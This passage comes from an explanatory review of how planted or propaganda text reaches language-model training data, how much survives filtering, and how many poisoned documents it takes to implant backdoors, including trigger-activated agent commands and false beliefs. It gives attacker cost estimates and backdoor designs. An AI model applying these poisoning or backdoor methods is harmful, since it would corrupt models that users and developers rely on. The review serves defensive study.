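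Unlike the other tests, NPR's experiment compared chatbots with ordinary search engines. The chatbots left false narratives unchallenged less often than the search engines did. NPR counted a search engine as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. NPR asked all its questions in English, and the language of a question can greatly affect the answer. In a France 24 test described by Pplware, Copilot rejected a false story about a Danish student's death when asked in English and French, but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian.

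Companies can correct live search quickly, though not always completely. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, then began using the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Material from those sites appeared in 30 of 34 answers without the list and in only one with it. But blocking a site doesn't supply the missing reliable source, and Claude agreed with the false claim in 10 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to show any effect.

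### Has it reached training data?

DFRLab found about 40,000 English-language pages from the Pravda network in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. A monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 pages were in one crawl, they would make up only about 0.002% of it. DFRLab predicts that the pages will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but developers may filter them out before training.

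The researchers couldn't test whether a model had learned from Pravda pages. They needed a large model that hadn't been fine-tuned for conversation, and chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Its training data ended in December 2023, before the Pravda network had published most of its articles. More than two years after that cutoff, researchers looking for an effect still had no suitable model.

They did test the model on older propaganda, by giving it an article's opening sentence and checking whether it continued with the original text. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. This is strong evidence that the text was in Llama's training data, but it doesn't show that a chatbot built on the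 model would repeat the claims when asked about such laboratories.

The same method failed to recover anything from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian campaign known as Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages in 2023. DFRLab takes this as a sign that archived pages don't always end up in a model. It may also mean that the model trained on the pages without memorising them, which evidently can happen. When Bergmanis and colleagues gave their own model the first half of each of 965 documents from its training data, only 51 of its continuations overlapped substantially with the original wording, and most of those were translations or computer code.

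Reliable text can also influence a model through training. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers about false narratives once they enter its training data.

Bergmanis and colleagues removed the network's domains, along with those of Russian media under EU sanctions, and believe they were the first to filter state propaganda from a language model's training data. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted that text into 200 topics and removed those with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects. These topics made up about 5% of the Russian documents. This filter, too, relied on a proxy for harm, in this case topic, so it would have removed an accurate history of the war along with the propaganda.

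## How much planted text survives real data pipelines?

DFRLab counted Pravda pages in Common Crawl, but that count doesn't show how many a developer's filters would have removed. Two groups of researchers have come closer to an answer by running unwanted text through published pipelines and measuring its survival rate, the share of planted items still present after a given stage. Graf and colleagues simulated comments on ordinary web pages, while Zhang and colleagues tracked the output of tools that website owners already use against AI crawlers.

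### Comments on ordinary pages

Graf and colleagues simulated comments on 181,857 crawled pages and applied the filters that Olmo 3's developers published. This table gives the three probabilities in their formula, and its last column shows how an attacker who tried a million random pages would fare.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Left from 1,000,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| The page accepts a comment | 3.4% | 34,000 |
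| The comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page survives filtering | 5.5% | 1,340 |

The product is:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

This is where the estimate of about 190,000 attempts for 250 surviving documents comes from.

Most of the 190,000 attempts would fail because the page has nowhere to post a comment. Only about 6,300 would produce a comment, and about one in 25 of those comments would reach the corpus.

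The estimate probably favours the attacker in one respect, because it ignores websites' protection against bots. The researchers didn't post on real websites because doing so could have harmed the sites and their users. In 100 of the archive files from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl, they found 372,883 pages with a comment system, 85% of which used WordPress. Fewer than a quarter let visitors comment without creating an account.

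Few comments survive the filtering stage, mostly because the filters reject the pages they appear on. Olmo 3's rule-based filters discard about 85% of all crawled pages before deduplication, and its quality classifier then removes more. A 50-token comment would make up less than 4% of a page of 1,329 tokens, the average length in the DCLM comparison, so it would rarely affect whether the page passes. A comment under a well-written recipe should usually survive, but if the same comment were on a page of product codes, the filters would discard it with the page.

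Rewording planted comments doesn't seem to help them survive much. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise comments over several rounds, and survival did not increase significantly. The comments included false scientific claims, defamation of public figures and false statements about which company had made a model. One comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The classifier labeled the page containing it as education and jobs, and the page's quality score was about 300 times the minimum needed to pass.

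If neither careful wording nor an absurd claim changes whether a comment survives filtering, survival depends on the page carrying it. This also makes 0.13% a poor guide to any particular site, because the average includes a huge number of pages that would have been filtered out whatever anyone wrote on them.

### Adverts and rewritten pages

Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text adverts. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders that a browser would fill later. Adverts might otherwise be an easier way to plant text than comments, since an advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of pages without asking each site's owner.

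They then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser to see whether a more elaborate crawler would collect the adverts. Three-quarters of the slots filled with frames whose contents browsers keep separate from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained ordinary text, but advertisers wrote none of it. Two-thirds of this text was topic suggestions that Google shows when it has no advert, and the rest was stray code. The researchers left out sponsored articles and other advertising that a site's owner approves, so these results apply only to adverts that networks place automatically.

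Some planted text that gets past the filters may still disappear if the developer has a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had passed the quality filters. They asked GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, then checked what was left of four kinds of planted text.

| Planted content | Documents | Survived rewriting |
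|---|---|---|
| Claim that one brand or company is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |
| Trigger attached to unsafe answers | 300 | 6.7% |
| Trigger followed by random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repetition of the preceding text | 310 | 1.0% |

Only about a third of the documents with brand claims kept them in question-and-answer form.

If a backdoor trigger has a 6.7% chance of surviving rewriting, an attacker would need nearly 3 million attempts, instead of 190,000, to get 250 documents with an intact trigger into the corpus. This assumes that the developer trains only on the rewritten pages and not also on the originals, which still contain the triggers.

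Rewriting was much less effective at removing the unsafe answers themselves, which survived in 70.0% of the documents that contained them. These answers came from a collection of harmful conversations, so GPT-4o mini evidently did not reliably filter out harmful content while paraphrasing.

### Training on the planted comparisons

Graf and colleagues tested how surviving text affects a model by training models of five sizes with planted comparisons at three rates. The table shows how many percentage points each model's preference moved towards the attacker's choice, compared with a clean model of the same size. The first number in each cell is the shift after pretraining, and the second is what remained after fine-tuning on chat and safety examples.

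| Model size (parameters) | 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% of tokens | 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 |

At the lowest poisoning rate, one planted token in 100,000, the shift after pretraining rose from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. A hundred times as much poison increased the largest model's shift only to 19.0 points, so most of that effect was already present at the lowest rate.

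Fine-tuning also removed more of the effect from the larger models. At the highest poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest kept about 14%. After fine-tuning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model had a shift of 2 to 3 points at every poisoning rate. I would not conclude much from differences this small, since the results are averaged over only three pairs of companies and don't rise steadily with the amount of poison.

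These results are hard to extrapolate to the models people use. If both trends continued, a very large model would be easier to influence during pretraining but would lose more of that influence afterwards. The experiment doesn't show which trend would matter more at several hundred times the size.

The survival rate and the training results give a rough estimate of how many comments an attacker would need to attempt. If a developer trains on 4 trillion tokens of web text and each planted comment has 50 tokens, reaching the lowest tested rate, 0.001%, would take 40 million planted tokens, or 800,000 surviving comments. At a survival rate of 0.13%, the attacker would need about 600 million attempts, of which some 20 million would be on pages that accept comments.

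This campaign would be far larger than the one for a backdoor, and it would shift the fine-tuned model by about 2 points. Large spam operations do send that many messages, but 20 million comments would be hard to hide from the sites that receive them. An attacker would need fewer comments for a language with little text online. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could more easily fill a large share of the corpus in such a language, which puts its speakers at greater risk.

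### Faulty text and code from anti-AI tools

The comments were simulated, but Zhang and colleagues used real material, much of it from Poison Fountain, a data-poisoning service that supplies deliberately faulty text and code when a website forwards a crawler's request. Each document is entirely poison, with no harmless text around it, so the study tests whether pipelines detect bad content, not whether splicing hides it.

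The researchers collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026. Three annotators read a sample of 322 and found at least one error in 68% of them. One was an ordinary-looking report of a baseball game between the Kansas City Royals and the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that doesn't exist. A piece of code had two branches swapped, so the program would have saved an empty value whenever it had a real one.

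In a test, the filters used on the training data for StarCoder2, a family of language models that write code, kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain files, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered files from GitHub. The filters remove duplicates, machine-generated files and files with odd formatting, and the faulty code looked normal by all these measures. A computer could parse nearly all of it. Filtering barely changed the share of audited files with errors, which was 66.5% before and 65.2% afterwards.

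This survival rate assumes the code is already in a public repository. StarCoder2's pipeline collects code from repositories, but Poison Fountain serves its code to web crawlers, so someone would first have to upload it to a repository. At least one other tool does this automatically.

The text results varied much more. The researchers rebuilt the pipelines for three web corpora and ran real material through them for comparison.

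| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Documents already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |
| Text from Nepenthes, a crawler tarpit | 5.6 to 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |

DCLM's pipeline seems to have blocked Poison Fountain's text, but it also removed almost everything else. It kept a larger share of the tarpit's nonsense than of real documentation or documents that FineWeb's developers had already accepted. A low survival rate for planted text is evidence of good detection only if harmless text survives much more often.

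Poison Fountain survived FineWeb's pipeline less often than ordinary English pages did, and survived C4's about as often. Among crawled pages that passed the language check, 33% survived FineWeb's pipeline and 47% survived C4's. Poison Fountain survived both pipelines more often than the average crawled page, but that comparison can mislead because only 28% of those pages were in English, and the pipelines removed most of the others for that reason.

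A single rule, which requires most words on a page to contain a letter, removed nearly all the Poison Fountain text that the pipelines filtered out. Much of the text imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols. The rule removed real documentation even more often. FineWeb's pipeline kept 27 of the 158 audited text documents, and 23 of the 27 contained errors. That is a higher share than before filtering, but the sample is too small to show that filtering made the text worse.

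Classifiers trained to recognise good writing did no better. When applied directly, DCLM's classifier scored 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text above its threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. It also accepted 89.7% of the output of a second tarpit, Iocaine, whose pages contain strings of words, titles and links but no article. In the pipeline, however, other stages removed Iocaine's pages before they reached the classifier.

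### The same nonsense in a different layout

A tarpit that a blogger built for their own website did much better than Nepenthes and Iocaine, with 69% of its archived pages surviving FineWeb's pipeline. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues copied the layout of its pages, filled it with meaningless text generated from nineteenth-century scientific prose, and then changed one layout feature at a time.

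FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9% of the unmodified imitation text. That share fell to 16.4% when the researchers removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, although the text made no less sense. Adding more links to each page reduced survival in C4's pipeline from 49.2% to 28.6% but had no effect in FineWeb's, because FineWeb's text extractor discarded the links as navigation before the filters ran.

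Rules about punctuation and links help filter out badly made pages because real writing usually follows certain conventions. But the rules check only for those conventions, so meaningless text that follows them can pass. The experiment helps explain why carrier pages matter so much in Graf and colleagues' results. A comment on an established site gets a suitable layout from the site.

The researchers also tested poisoned examples from three earlier studies in which the poison had changed a model's behaviour. Survival rates for the poisoned documents and their clean originals differed by at most 6.4 percentage points in either direction. Some poisoned documents were more likely to survive than their originals because the poison had made a short document longer or replaced a curt refusal with a fluent answer.

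### What has already reached public datasets

A document that could survive a reconstructed pipeline still has to be found by a crawler before it can reach a real corpus. Zhang and colleagues found 564 tarpit and poison documents in six of Common Crawl's monthly crawls from 2026. Of these, 495 came from Nepenthes, 55 from the blogger's tarpit and only 14 from Poison Fountain.

This count leaves out 4,353 documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, because nobody had disclosed those addresses in the Reddit discussions the researchers used. Including them would make the total almost nine times as large. Five other disclosed addresses contributed nothing, for ordinary reasons such as a server rejecting the crawler for making too many requests. The tools' developers ran all the sites that did contribute, so the numbers don't show how much poison comes from other people's websites.

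The single tarpit page found in FineWeb provides a small check on the reconstructed pipelines. Common Crawl had saved 53 Nepenthes pages early enough for FineWeb to include them. The researchers searched the parts of FineWeb built from two of the relevant crawls, which had captured 36 of those pages. Their version of FineWeb's pipeline kept 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages, so about one of the 36 should have survived, and they found one. It contained a phrase about "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter had given it a 98.5% confidence score for English.

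One page is too little evidence to confirm the estimate, but finding ten, or finding none after a much larger search, would have cast doubt on it. The page also shows that the measured failures happen outside the laboratory.

None of this shows that the tools have harmed a model. The researchers didn't train anything on the material, and 14 Poison Fountain documents among billions would probably have no effect. They also point out that nobody can track the service's output by searching for copies, since every error they confirmed appeared only once in their 2,000 samples.

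### Poison that a quality filter caught

Quality filters remove some poisoned text. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a dataset's owner to find out whether someone else has trained a model on it. The owner adds specially constructed text that teaches the model a secret response to a secret prompt, though neither appears in the data. In the experiments, this worked when the added text made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens.

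The researchers ran an existing Nvidia quality classifier over the poisoned data, and it rated every poison as low quality. A developer who discarded low-quality text would have removed them all.

This is the clearest success for a quality filter in any of these studies, but the poison was unusually easy to catch. Bouaziz and colleagues chose each token for its effect on the model, without trying to produce readable sentences, so the text was gibberish made of fragments of unrelated words run together. It also wasn't embedded in a harmless document. They acknowledge that the method isn't stealthy enough to escape notice, but warn that later versions might be.

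They suggest that a developer could also use perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Gibberish is normally hard to predict. But perplexity would not help against Poison Fountain, whose text Zhang and colleagues found more predictable than real web text from FineWeb. It can separate language from noise, but it can't identify fluent text about things that don't exist, such as the Fort Worth Astros.

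These results fit the rewriting experiment, in which random characters almost always disappeared and fluent claims usually survived. An attacker who needs strange text for a technical effect will find it much harder to get past ordinary filters than one who only wants to spread a falsehood.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Earlier research focused on ways to get material into a dataset without passing its filters. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied image datasets, such as LAION-5B, that consist of links. The makers of these datasets check an image when they add its link, but each developer downloads the image later. If the website's domain name has expired in the meantime, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the same address.

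Researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of the dataset's about 400 million links. They bought some expired domains to see whether anyone still requested the images, and recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served no images. In a separate test on their own copy of the data, replacing 1,000 images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

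This attack gets around the dataset's filters because the dataset's makers checked one image and the developer trains on another. The mismatch resembles the one in salted email, except that it arises over time instead of through display settings. A developer who filtered the images again after downloading them would have another chance to catch the change. The $60 estimate doesn't account for this second check.

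Carlini and colleagues also considered Wikipedia, which many developers train on using regular snapshots. A snapshot preserves a malicious edit even if a volunteer removes it an hour later. Using records of past edits, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles in time for a snapshot. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits to test this, and they thought limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

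The 6.5% for Wikipedia and the 0.13% for comments are not comparable because the Wikipedia figure covers only whether an edit gets into the snapshot, while the comment figure also accounts for text extraction and filtering. Graf and colleagues say the earlier work did not follow poisoned text through those later stages.

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They searched two image datasets for domains where both the owner and the images had changed, and found nothing malicious; the only suspicious match was a domain whose new owner was showing adverts. After they reported the weakness, six datasets added cryptographic hashes, which let developers reject any image that has changed since its link was added. The tarpit page in FineWeb is therefore notable, even though its makers wanted to waste crawlers' time, not change a model's beliefs.

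### Pipelines and filters that remain untested

All these survival rates come from pipelines with public designs. Graf and colleagues used only Olmo 3's, and Zhang and colleagues used four others. The large AI companies don't publish their filters, and their crawlers may visit different pages from Common Crawl's. Their pipelines could be much better at removing planted text. They could also have the same weaknesses, since many companies face the same problem of sorting billions of pages cheaply.

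The tests also concern quality filters almost entirely. C4's list of blocked words was the only stage resembling a safety filter, and it performed badly. It rejected about half of the imitation tarpit pages because the scientific prose they were based on discussed sexual selection, the theory of how animals choose their mates. Removing these meaningless pages did no harm, but the list would also have rejected a good biology textbook.

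Some current pipelines include a more capable safety filter. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes using a neural classifier to detect sensitive content in English and Chinese web pages before deduplication and quality scoring. Neither of the two main studies tested such a filter. It would presumably let through a planted claim about cars but might catch a passage of weapon instructions.

A brief literature search found no end-to-end test in which researchers spliced harmful text into harmless pages and measured how much a safety filter removed before training. The closest evidence is from the *LongGuard* experiments, where chatbot safety classifiers missed far more harmful samples when Wikipedia text surrounded them. But those classifiers were built for conversations, and the experiments didn't include the other stages of a training pipeline.

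EleutherAI ran a safety filter over a full training corpus and studied the models trained on what was left, but it didn't plant passages in harmless documents and count how many got through. Its researchers suspect that filtering works well against dangerous scientific knowledge because that knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents. If so, even a low survival rate could matter, because a few spliced passages might restore much of what the filter removed.

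## How much hidden material does a model need to learn from it?

A planted passage that gets past the filters has an effect only if the model learns from it, and it may be only a few sentences in a long page about another subject. The best evidence that models learn from such fragments comes from English web pages, which often contain a little French or German. Researchers noticed years ago that models were learning from this text.

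### Scraps of other languages

An early example is GPT-2, which picked up basic French from English documents. In 2019, Radford, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that it had begun to learn tasks such as translation after training on millions of web pages, without any examples prepared for the purpose. Rathi and Radford reprint one of its training sentences, in which the writer says he is not especially clever, then adds in French that he is no imbecile.

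Radford's team had only about 10 megabytes of French text, scattered across the corpus in small pieces. That is perhaps 1.5 million words, or fifteen long novels. The researchers could still get the model to use French with a suitable prompt. They had no matching model trained without the French text, so they couldn't measure how much it had contributed.

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for translations in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM could translate between many languages although nobody had deliberately included translations in its 780 billion training tokens. The researchers split the training text into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens, each from a single document, and searched them for English mixed with any of 44 other languages. About 1.4% of the pieces were bilingual, and 0.34% contained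 at least one sentence and its translation. In total, they found more than 30 million translated pairs.

Researchers read 100 of the English-French pieces to see how the text in the two languages was related. In 24, the English and French passages were unrelated and only shared a page. Another 21 quoted names or book titles in the original language, and 10 were conversations that switched between languages. Twenty contained translations, and 20 had looser connections, such as a summary in the other language. The remaining five were detection errors.

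The French-English pairs in PaLM's data were surprisingly good training material. The researchers trained a small, dedicated translation system on 3.3 million of them, and it scored 37.3 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one. A system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset scored 38.1.

The researchers trained smaller versions of PaLM, removing more of the bilingual text each time, to find out how much it mattered to a general language model. Examples with translated sentences made up only 0.5% of the full training set. The researchers replaced the removed text with other text, so every model trained on the same amount. The table gives average BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no sample translations in the prompt.

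| Text removed before training | Model with 1 billion parameters | Model with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Examples with translated sentences | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| All bilingual examples | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| Everything identified as non-English | 1.1 | 17.3 |

The smaller model lost more than half its score when the researchers removed that 0.5%, while the larger one lost less than a tenth. Even after they removed everything identified as non-English, the larger model kept about 70% of its score. Briakou and colleagues explain that their language detector missed some foreign text, and that a larger model may learn more from the little that remains. They also suggest that the model may have used similarities between languages, since it could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet. A reader of English can guess the meaning of the French word "information"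 without studying French.

If the second explanation is right, the result is hard to apply to other subjects. A filter that removes a dangerous topic also leaves related harmless material in the training data, but that material may help a model learn the topic much less than English helps it learn French.

The study also shows that a test can easily underestimate what a model has learned. When the researchers asked the full-sized PaLM to translate out of English, it often answered in the wrong language. They then replaced the language's English name in the prompt with its native name, such as "Français", a form they had found in the training data. Average quality rose from 31 to 45 on chrF, another 100-point scale for translations. A developer who prompts a model in only one way could likewise conclude wrongly that a filter has removed some knowledge.

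### Influence within a single document

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if a particular document were added to its training data. Training a new model for every document would be far too expensive. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) developed an approximation that made the method practical for models with up to 52 billion parameters, described in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

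A model's training error on a document is the sum of its errors on each token, so researchers can also estimate the influence of each token. Rathi and Radford report that in this work, influence could vary substantially between tokens in the same document. In an article about growing vegetables in water, the half-sentence on salmonella could therefore affect a model's medical answers more than the paragraphs around it. A score for the whole article indicates little about what the model will learn from that half-sentence.

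Influence functions give only estimates, and a few tokens with a large influence might not be enough to teach a skill on their own. The estimates do fit the language results, in which the useful material was often a small part of a document.

### Backdoors and the 250 documents

How much material an attacker needs depends on the aim. The clearest figures are for backdoors and come from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would work regardless of model size. Earlier researchers had usually described poison as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger models should be harder to attack because they train on more text and would need proportionally more poison.

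The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random points. Each document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

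With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, it worked at every size, although those documents made up a much smaller share of the larger training sets:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

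The perplexity of the models' output rose by more than 200 after the trigger. The researchers considered a rise of 50 enough to make the text noticeably worse.

Larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the extra clean text. But extra clean text made little difference even to models of the same size, so model size probably isn't the whole explanation. The trigger's rarity may matter more. If a phrase hardly ever appears in ordinary documents, training on those documents does little to make the model unlearn what follows it.

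Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training with poison at rates from 0.1% to 5%. Whatever the rate, the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true when they poisoned fine-tuning data, even as they raised the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

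The figure of 250 applies to narrow conditions. The largest model was small by current standards. The researchers didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot, and they left open whether more complicated behaviours need more data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Gibberish also has a disadvantage for attackers, because language-model rewriting removed nearly all the random text in tests by Graf and colleagues.

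### A more complicated behaviour

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up both open questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command the attacker chose. The researchers planted it only in the pretraining data, then put each model through three stages of clean fine-tuning.

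A test task counted as a success if the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts, which favors the attacker. When poison made up 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens, the success rate on tasks containing a rare trigger was 10.5% for a model with 4 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs. The rates for models with 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters were 4.0% and 2.1%. With a different kind of trigger, made of text that could occur naturally, the largest model's rate was 92.7%.

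Fine-tuning did little to remove the backdoor. In one run with the rare trigger, the success rate fell from 22.5% after the first stage of fine-tuning to 20.0% after the last. The success rate depended much more on the amount of poison. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the training tokens, it was only 1.4%. That result comes from a single run, and a run with twenty times as much poison had a rate of 0.8%, so neither number is precise.

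Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents were much shorter than Souly's 250. At 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, the 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens in total, while Souly's 250 contained about 420,000. Hu and colleagues also measured success after fine-tuning, which Souly's team didn't do for backdoors planted in pretraining. The comparison suggests that 250 documents aren't enough to plant every behaviour, but it doesn't show that a complicated backdoor needs far more than ten times as many documents as a simple one, because document length and later training also differed.

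### Which effects survive later training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, compared poisoning attacks with four different aims under the same conditions. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models to be helpful and safe, first on examples of good answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They counted an effect as persistent if they could still measure it after fine-tuning.

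| What the poison was meant to do | Needs a trigger? | Effect after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in answer to as many as 100% of prompts |
| Make it repeat private text from its prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Make it comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent loss of safety |
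| Make it prefer a product or believe a false fact | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

The third attack failed, but when a harmful request contained the trigger, the models often produced broken text instead of refusing or complying. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that the models were too weak to learn such a complex pattern, so a more capable model might behave differently. Earlier work had found that some backdoors survived safety training, but the researchers had planted those backdoors by fine-tuning a finished model.

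For the beliefs, the researchers wrote 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as whether Texas is larger than California. Each had 40 differently worded questions for training and 10 more for testing. The bias carried over to the test questions. It needed no trigger, so it affected anyone who asked about the subject.

They tried lower poisoning rates only for gibberish. That effect survived fine-tuning at a rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens, and was nearly as strong at 0.01% as at 0.1%. The same small amount may not change a belief as reliably. In Graf and colleagues' training runs with planted comparisons, most of the shift in preference disappeared after fine-tuning. Clean text may also contain plenty of evidence about whether Texas is larger than California, but it contains none about an invented trigger. Some kinds of poisoning therefore seem to depend more than others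 on their share of the data.

AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government site about patient safety, describes an experiment by Alber, Yang and colleagues. The team, led by the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann at the New York hospital system NYU Langone, simulated an attack by implanting false medical information in a popular training dataset.

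*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber's team in which misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, which was also the lowest rate Graf's team tested. Harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard language tests didn't change, so a developer who relied on those tests would have had no warning. Alber's team also built a checker that compared answers with a database of medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, although about a fifth of the answers it flagged were harmless.

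The 4.8% increase is modest, but the attack needed no trigger, so anyone who asked about a medicine could get a wrong answer. The figure doesn't measure how much of the effect would remain after fine-tuning.

### Restoring what a filter removed

A backdoor is one association between a trigger and a response, and each poisoned document repeats it, so 250 documents give the model 250 examples of the same association. But restoring knowledge that a filter has removed usually requires teaching the model many different things.

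Suppose a developer has filtered out everything about repairing mechanical watches. A model would have to learn what the parts are called, the order in which they come out, how tightly each screw should turn and what a fault sounds like. In a very simple estimate:

passages needed = number of separate facts × varied passages needed per fact

If watch repair involved 300 facts and a model needed 20 passages to learn each one, the attacker would need 6,000 passages. Both numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a count from a backdoor experiment can't be used to estimate how many passages it takes to teach a skill. At the 0.13% survival rate for comments, getting 6,000 passages through would take about 4.6 million attempts, compared with about 190,000 attempts for 250 passages. Posting the same passage 6,000 times would take as much work and might teach the model only one step.

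The passages probably have to vary because models don't always connect different statements of the same fact. Grosse and colleagues found that a training document's influence fell to nearly zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order. So a sentence that names a tool and then its purpose may do little to help a model answer a user who describes the purpose and asks for the tool.

The true number could also be much lower than the formula implies. A model trained on text about clocks, gears and lubricants has already learned part of what a watch repairer knows, and may lack only a few details. EleutherAI suspects that dangerous scientific knowledge is precise and sits in few documents, which would also suggest a lower number.

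The available experiments suggest that teaching a model knowledge usually takes more text than planting a backdoor. The poison in Souly's backdoor experiment came to about 420,000 tokens. When EleutherAI fine-tuned its filtered models on biology papers, 300 million tokens, about 700 times as many, restored only part of the lost performance. The comparison is loose because the papers weren't chosen to fill the specific gaps the filter had left. An attacker who knew what was missing could use far less text.

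Models may still learn from material that a filter misses. The larger of the two small PaLM models kept much of its ability to translate into English after filtering removed non-English text, and missed text is one likely reason. Briakou and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Blevins and Zettlemoyer, which found enough foreign text in supposedly English corpora to help explain why models trained on them could handle other languages.

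Rathi and Radford saw something similar with medicine. Models trained after document-level filtering kept more medical ability than models trained after token-level filtering. The first group may have learned from medical fragments in documents that passed the filter, although whole medical documents that the filter missed could have contributed too. They also found that labelling errors made filtering less effective, and they warn that a model that learns efficiently may need only a few mislabelled examples to learn what the filter was meant to remove.

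These studies show that material left after filtering can matter, but they don't identify the smallest amount that would restore a skill. Briakou and colleagues removed text in large blocks, and their larger model did better than their smaller one when trained on what remained. An amount too small to teach a test model the skill might therefore be enough for a larger model.

### Whole documents and spliced passages

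Most of the controlled experiments didn't involve splicing. The material took these forms:

| Work | Form of the material | Inside unrelated text? |
|---|---|---|
| Radford and colleagues | French phrases in English pages | Yes, by accident |
| Briakou and colleagues | Foreign text and translations in ordinary documents | Sometimes, by accident |
| Souly and colleagues | Ordinary opening, then a trigger and gibberish | Partly |
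| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Complete chat-style documents | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Complete documents written for the attack | No |

Souly's documents come closest to deliberate splicing. But the gibberish was usually longer than the ordinary opening, whereas a spliced passage might make up only 5% of the document it is hidden in. The ordinary text also led straight into the trigger, so the model could learn that the trigger switches the text to gibberish, whatever kind of text came before. A comment about cars at the bottom of a recipe page has no such connection to the recipe.

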